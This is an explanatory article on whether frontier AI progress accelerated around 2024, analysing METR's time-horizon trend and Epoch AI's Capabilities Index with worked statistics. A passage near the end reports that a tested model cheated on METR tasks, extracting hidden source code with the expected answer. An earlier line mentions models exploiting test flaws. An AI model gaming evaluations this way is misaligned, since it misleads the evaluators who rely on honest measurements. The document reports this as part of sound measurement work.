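# Did AI progress speed up when reasoning models arrived? Analyses of a break in the trend

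## What it means for AI progress to speed up

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the results against each model's release date. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that the line on these plots had become steeper in 2024. It is a separate question whether it did, when, by how much, and how sure anyone can be, and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers fit a line to the data.

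On 12 September 2024 OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models open to the public. Growth on two widely used measures appears to have sped up at about that time. One is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time for models released since 2024 than for the whole period since 2019. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so the break only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models.

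### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever tends to earn a good score. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, released that December, solved 74%.

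OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking about each question. Developers could therefore improve performance in new ways, with limits different from those on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on a large body of text. That is a reason to think the growth rate could change. But the gains were uneven. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks, so the change should be larger on a measure made up mostly of code and mathematics than on one made up of writing.

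### Scale and baseline

Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the scale used and the earlier rate it is compared with. If a time horizon doubles every six months, it goes from 10 minutes to 20, 40, 80 and then 160. In minutes, each gain is twice the last, so the plot curves upward. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same readings lie on a straight line because the doubling time is constant. Progress speeds up on this scale only when the doubling time gets shorter.

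Evidence supports treating steady doubling as the norm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

A doubling time of D days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/D) in a year. METR's doubling time for the whole period is 196 days, or 1.86 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year. Its doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, or 4.10 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 17. One could report the same change as a doubling time 55% shorter, 2.2 times as many doublings a year, or a yearly multiple nearly five times as large. The slope ratio, which is the later rate of progress divided by the earlier one, is 2.2, because the slope of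 a line on a logarithmic scale is its number of doublings per year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same conversion with rounder figures, describing growth of about 10-fold a year against 3.3-fold as "twice as fast in log space".

Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings. That would take about four years if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and under two years if it doubles every 89 days.

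On the ECI, steady progress means gaining the same number of points each year, so the slope ratio is calculated directly from points per year rather than from doubling times. Progress that is steady in points may not also be steady in doublings of the time horizon.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of scale. METR's 196-day doubling time is an average over the whole period, including the fast years, so comparing it with 89 days tends to understate any real change. A baseline taken from an unusually slow period has the opposite effect. No model beat GPT-4's ECI score from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so an analyst who used those eleven months as the "before" period would find a large acceleration regardless of what followed.

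### A change of slope, a jump, or a curve

A score can rise above its old trend in several ways. The invented series below have readings at equal intervals, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
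| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 17 | 20 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 32 |

With a slope change, the score gains 2 points per reading up to the fifth and 4 points per reading after it. With a level shift, the score jumps once, by 8 points instead of 2, and then goes back to gaining 2 per reading. With smooth acceleration, each gain is half a point larger than the one before, so the trend doesn't break at any particular date.

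The average gain over the last four steps is 2 times the average over the first four for the slope change, 1.75 times for the level shift and 2.1 times for the smooth curve. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that progress had roughly doubled in all three cases. But if each pattern continues for four more readings, the scores will be 50, 40 and 55, respectively. The same problem arises with real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to METR's results and finds that they "agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future".

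Epidemiologists have a standard tool for separating a jump from a change of slope. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out a regression that, slightly rearranged, is

score = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − t₀)·X

where t is the date, t₀ is the date of the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old slope is b, the jump is c, and d is the change in slope, so the slope ratio is (b + d)/b. Smooth acceleration has no place in this equation and needs a curved term instead.

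Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as their worked example. They assumed a sudden change in the level of hospital admissions and no change in slope, because earlier medical evidence suggested that the acute heart risk from passive smoking fades quickly. They insist on choosing the shape of the effect in advance, since analysts who choose it after looking at the outcome data are more likely to mistake random fluctuation for an effect. For AI, there is little prior evidence to guide that choice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's first paper on the time horizon, thought that training models to act as agents could either raise the growth rate or give a one-time boost.

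Analyses in this field often use a piecewise linear fit, which joins two straight lines at the breakpoint that gives the smallest errors. Because the lines have to meet, the fit can't represent a jump and shows it as a steeper second line instead. The best such fit to the level-shift series above has a slope of 2.0 before the break and 3.4 after it, and it puts the break between the third and fourth readings, well before the jump. An estimated breakpoint some months before a model's release is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't contribute to the change.

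### The frontier series

Most of these analyses follow only the frontier, meaning the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. This leaves out most of the models on the market.

Epoch AI's frontier includes only models that set a new ECI record, which leaves 17 of 149 models over four years. GPT-4 set the record at 125.8 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus (126.6), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) raised it in turn between February and May 2024, followed by o1-mini (136.4) in September and o1 (142.3) in December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is excluded because it scored 130.0, below Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rule also excludes o1-preview, which came out on the same day as o1-mini and scored about a point less.

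A fit with two slopes and a breakpoint has to divide those 17 points between its two lines, so a single model can move the result. The record scores are also uncertain. The interval around Gemini 1.5 Pro's score runs from 125 to 134, which includes the estimates for the three previous record-holders. A running maximum also favours overestimates, because an overestimated model enters the series and then keeps better models out of the series until one passes its inflated score.

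METR's series also has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to test every notable release. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A flat stretch in the plot may therefore reflect missing tests rather than a lack of improvement.

### AIC, BIC and the bootstrap

Two lines joined at a breakpoint will always fit at least as well as one line, because the single line is just the special case in which both slopes are equal. Better fit alone therefore proves nothing, and analysts use scores that charge for each extra parameter. The usual ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For ordinary least-squares fits they are

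AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k
BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of points, k the number of fitted parameters and RSS the sum of the squared errors. Lower is better.

A single line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. The piecewise fit has four, since it adds a second slope and the date of the break. With 17 points, the two extra parameters add 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC. To score better than the single line, the piecewise fit has to cut the squared error by more than about 21% on AIC and 28% on BIC.

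Only the difference between two AIC scores is meaningful. Halving the difference and taking the exponential gives a rough ratio of support, so a gap of 2 favours the better-scoring fit by about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10 by about 150 to 1. On small samples, AIC penalizes complicated fits too little. A corrected version, AICc, adds another 2.5 or more to the penalty for the breakpoint when there are 17 data points.

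AIC and BIC compare only the models that an analyst chooses to fit. The smooth series above has no break, yet a piecewise fit removes more than nine tenths of the squared error left by a single line and scores much better on both criteria. A better score for two lines than for one is evidence against a constant rate. To argue for a sudden break, an analyst also has to compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

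AIC and BIC help to choose the shape of the trend, while the bootstrap shows roughly how much the estimates could vary. The analyst draws a random sample of the same size from the data, putting each point back after drawing it, then refits the line and repeats this thousands of times. With 17 points, a typical resample leaves out about six and repeats some of the others. If the slope ratio stays well above 1 in nearly all the refits, the apparent speedup does not depend on just one or two points.

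The uncertainty an interval covers depends on what the analyst resamples. Epoch AI resamples models, so its intervals show how much the results might change with a somewhat different set of releases. For their main trend, Kwa and colleagues resample families of tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts, and keep the list of models fixed. Their interval shows how much the doubling time might change with other tasks of the same kind, so it can be narrow even when the trend since 2024 is based on only a few models.

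## METR's time horizon and the shorter doubling time since 2024

METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024 depends on several steps of measurement and curve fitting. Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones, or recent models more than old ones, change the slope of the trend line and can be mistaken for an acceleration. The slope stays the same if an error changes every model's horizon by the same factor, since this only moves the line up or down.

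### From timed experts to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute. Working out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

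To find these lengths, METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. METR usually has about four attempts per task, according to a statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in the version of the suite it introduced in January 2026, so it relied on an expert's judgement for those.

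AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools, makes six independent runs per task and scores the results automatically. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

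ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the model's probability of success, and p/(1 − p) is its odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer, with each doubling of t multiplying them by e^(−β). At p = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 36% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task. A model therefore fails many tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about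 a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier horizons:

log₂(H) = a + T/D

where H is the horizon, T the release date in days and D the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models and METR did not build it into the method. METR did build in the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which turns out to matter for the years around 2024.

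### The March 2025 estimate

Kwa and colleagues studied 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at around 50 minutes. In their abstract, they say only that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They estimated the faster rate from about six models.

One of METR's own checks showed little sign of a speedup. When METR left out the very short tasks and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. This result can be consistent with a later speedup because the horizon grew slowly at the start of those years, and a slow year followed by a fast one can average out to something close to the long-run rate. On the old tasks, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-4o, released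 fourteen months later, had one of 9.2 minutes, which is less than one doubling. Measuring from 2024, at the end of this slow period, also helps make the later rate look fast.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems with human time estimates, and found a doubling time shorter than seven months. They suspect that the time estimates are too low for the easy problems. If so, the measured horizons are too short for older models, which solve mainly easy problems, and the trend line is too steep.

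Other errors do not affect the slope. When METR had outside contractors fix issues in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. Horizons measured in maintainers' time would be far shorter than the published ones, but the doubling time would not change if the ratio is about the same for short and long tasks.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By late 2025, the best models succeeded at most of the 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of them, added 73 and revised 53 others, which brought the suite to 228. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. METR also moved its testing from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

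The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks (16%), compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite (43%), so the upper end of the scale now depended mostly on experts' guesses.

METR reported these doubling times, in days, with intervals in brackets where it gave them:

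| Models included | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The speedup already appeared in the old task suite, where the slope ratio was 1.8. The ratio rose to 2.2 on the new suite, so most of the acceleration remains even without the new tasks.

The uncertainty in the shorter doubling time is harder to judge, because METR gave no interval for either of its figures for the period since 2024. For models since 2023, the intervals from the two suites overlap considerably. Those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but the suites share many tasks, so their results should differ by less than the intervals allow. METR's explanation for the difference is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them,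 and therefore track a slightly different trend. Changing the suite shortened the doubling times by about a fifth, which is a fair indication of how much the choice of tasks can affect the result. That change is much smaller than the gap between 196 days and 89 days.

### How the new estimates steepened the line

METR attributes the steeper trend line to time horizon estimates that fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The changes for some of the main models, on a logarithmic scale, were as follows.

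| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

The two GPT-4 models help explain why the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but both came out before 2024, so they can't explain why the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Much of that fall seems to come from GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, near the start of the window. In the 560 days between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times on the old estimates, or once every 113 days, and 6.0 times on the new ones, or once every 93 days. These doubling times are close to METR's figures for the whole window,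 and most of the extra doubling comes from the lower new estimate for GPT-4o.

That estimate is uncertain. Either running the old tasks in Inspect or running the new tasks in Vivaria was enough to lower GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect, and concluded that these models were somewhat sensitive to how the software prompted them. The interval for GPT-4o on the new suite is 3 to 10 minutes. If its true horizon were 10 minutes, time horizons would have doubled every 112 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, which is close to the old figure.

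The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in the new fit. Some older models were no longer publicly available, and these three would have needed large changes to the testing software. Points at the far end of a line influence its slope the most, and these three did not move. Lowering the horizons of 2023 models and raising those of 2025 models mainly bent the middle of the series, and METR found that a straight line now fitted slightly less well. The unchanged doubling time is therefore not evidence that growth was steady.

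### Whether longer tasks are harder in proportion

On METR's scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises with human time in a straight line, whereas they estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for an AI, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

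The frontier passed through this flat region during the period in question. On the new suite, the horizon went from 5 minutes with GPT-4o to 57 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 287 days, doubling every 82 days. Some of that speed probably reflects the flat region. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, well above that region, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but much faster than every 196. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models, but they suggest that the flat region can explain part of the speedup and that much of it remains unexplained.

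The flat region doesn't explain the earlier lull. GPT-4 was already in that region in March 2023, so the time horizon should have been easy to extend, but on the new task suite the longest horizon of any model took fourteen months to rise from 3.5 minutes to 5.

The human times may also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while treating each human time as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. METR leaves out attempts in which a person failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

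ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, its time estimates for long tasks would be too short, so recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports and the true growth would be faster. Experts who overestimated the time needed for long tasks would have the opposite effect. If their guesses had doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.5, the frontier would really have doubled five times since GPT-4o instead of six, and the doubling time would be 112 days instead of 93. That difference would matter for forecasts, but the doubling time would still be shorter than the earlier trend of seven months.

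### Measurements since January 2026

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. It had applied too strong a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a curve is fitted to limited data. <br>

A penalty of this kind tends to flatten the curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer horizon. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. In a series that had doubled six times, lowering the final horizon by that much would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, so METR's January figure of 89 days is probably a few days too short.

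The horizons kept rising. The first three rows of the table are METR's estimates from January, before the correction. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR's data file, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
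|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 or more | 8.5–55 | 3.4 |

In January, Cotra calculated that if the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, frontier models would reach a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. She does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they take humans. When METR posted its result for Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

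### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can't rank models that complete every task in its suite. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, it needs both shorter and longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

For a rough estimate of the uncertainty, suppose METR has 31 tasks close to a model's horizon and the model either can or can't do each of them, so repeated runs add little information. The model's success rate then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With a β of 0.6, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 points. The 95% interval for the horizon therefore extends by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. With only 10 tasks near the horizon, the factor is a little over 4.

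This makes a change in the growth rate very hard to detect. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows by two doublings and one that doubles every 60 days grows by three, so they end up a factor of two apart. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 3.4 times its estimate. Comparing models directly is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals would be, because all the models attempt the same tasks and their estimates share some of the error. Sharing tasks helps less when only the newest model's estimate depends on the few longest tasks.

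The ceiling can also bias the result in either direction. If an analyst enters "16 hours or more" as 16 hours for one model and every stronger model that follows, the line flattens and progress seems to have slowed. If the analyst instead extends the fitted curve past the longest tasks, the horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The regularization mistake was an error of this second kind and made recent progress look faster than it was.

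Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating, so counting it as a failure may understate the horizon and counting it as a success may overstate it.

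These problems mostly concern 2026. The January estimate of the trend ends with Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, and METR still had 31 tasks of eight hours or more to test it on. The evidence for a speedup in 2024 is therefore stronger than any evidence from this suite of a further change since then.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

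That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. Press accounts compare it with an "original" rate of one doubling every four months. That rate matches the 131-day figure, not the seven-month estimate from March 2025, so the comparison shows at most a small change from the rate METR had already estimated for recent years. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is three doublings above that of Opus 4.5, which came out just under a year before the update. The seven-month rate would have produced fewer than two. The comparison is loose because the horizons come from different tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a return to the seven-month trend.

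The new suite also has tasks that depend on judgement, with answers a computer can't easily check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling time describes work with checkable results and may differ for other work.

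Adding longer tasks would let METR measure longer horizons for a while, but would take increasing amounts of expert time. A single attempt at a 200-hour task would occupy an expert for five working weeks, and METR would want several successful attempts for each task. In the forum discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor thinks it plausible that METR will be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon is above 200 hours. A horizon of 40 hours would reach 200 hours after a little over two doublings, or about eight months at the latest rate.

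## Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests, so harder tests can replace older ones that have become too easy. This avoids METR's shortage of long tasks. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted trend lines to four years of the index and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Most of the doubt about the size of the speedup comes from the earlier rate, which is based on six models, four of them released within about three months of each other. The later rate is based on eleven models, most of them well measured.

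### Building one scale from many tests

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can only separate models that find it neither too hard nor too easy. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the equation

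score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, in the same units. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each model has one C, and each benchmark has its own D and α. METR uses the same S-shaped curve but measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores.

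Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope, α, with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, α is 0.08, and a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from a score of 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, α is 0.21 and about 13 points are enough. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but frontier models soon go from low scores on it to high ones.

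The equation can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and that three invented models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

Solving the equation for capability gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. X's capability therefore equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Y's is 20 points higher. Y is also 10 points below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder than the easy one. Z is 10 points above the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so it is 40 points above X. Testing X and Z on the same benchmark would have revealed little, because the equation predicts that X would score 5% on the hard one and Z would score 98% on the easy one.

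The 40-point gap depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 92% on the easy benchmark, the gap would be about 44 points. Near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in score reflects a large difference in capability.

Real benchmarks have many models in common, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the total squared error, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They didn't use release dates or computing power in the fit, so any steady growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption, as with METR's horizons.

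The index depends on which benchmarks it includes, and Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also can't show how developers' models differ across tasks. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so a gain from letting a model think for longer counts as a gain in capability.

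Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with other benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with reported results, or about 3 points on Epoch AI's scale, but random splits often produced differences as large. Such a bias could look like an acceleration only if it had grown after 2024, and their test does not compare earlier years with later ones.

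### What a point is worth

Researchers have to set the zero and the unit of the scale by convention, because the data don't determine either. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so the predicted scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's.

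A rate of 15 points a year is therefore meaningful only relative to other distances on the scale, such as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, about three quarters of which it would cover in a year. The slope ratio doesn't depend on the unit, which cancels when one rate is divided by the other, but it still depends on the S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds by about 8 anywhere on the scale, so steady progress on the index means multiplying the odds by the same factor every year. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve.

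Index points can be roughly converted into doublings of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon closely, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is one doubling every 219 days, and 15.5 points a year is one every 118 days. These figures are close to the 196 and 109 days that METR reported on its old task suite.

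### The December 2025 fit

The index normally excludes models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark results. To get a longer baseline, Epoch AI included early models with at least three scores, though every early model that set a record had at least four. Only two data points remained for 2019 and 2020, so the analysis starts in December 2021. It covers 149 models released up to December 2025. Adding the early models barely changed the ranking of the rest. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd.

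Epoch AI then kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted the equation

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

where t is the release date and t₀ the date of the break. The last term is zero until the break, so the slope is b before it and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of t₀, leaving out dates near either end of the series. For each one it found the a, b and c with the smallest squared error, and it then chose the date with the smallest error of all. The 5,000 candidates amount to more than three a day, so any uncertainty about the date comes from the data and not from the search.

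The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. On the published scores, the two lines meet at about 129 points. If the earlier rate had continued, the record would have been about 143 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The extra 11 points would have taken another 16 months at that rate.

Epoch AI compared this fit with a single straight line:

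| Fit | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Adding a second line reduces the squared error by about 42%. With 17 points, two lines score better than one on AIC if the reduction exceeds 21%, and on BIC if it exceeds 28%. The odds in favour of two lines are 13.5 to 1 using AIC, 5.7 to 1 using BIC, and about 4 to 1 using AIC with the small-sample correction. This is decent evidence against a constant rate, but well short of conclusive.

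In an erratum, Epoch AI explains that it had fitted the two lines separately and then moved the second to meet the first. A commenter suggested that fitting both together would give a better result. The correction changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the break from 9 April to 8 April.

### How much the result varies

Epoch AI ran two kinds of bootstrap. In one, it drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 record-setting models and repeated the comparison between a one-line and a two-line fit on each. Two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

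In the other, it resampled the whole set of models and worked out a new list of record-holders each time. When a sample leaves out a record-holder, a weaker model may take its place. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would hold the record in the summer of 2024. The 90% intervals were as follows.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
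| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

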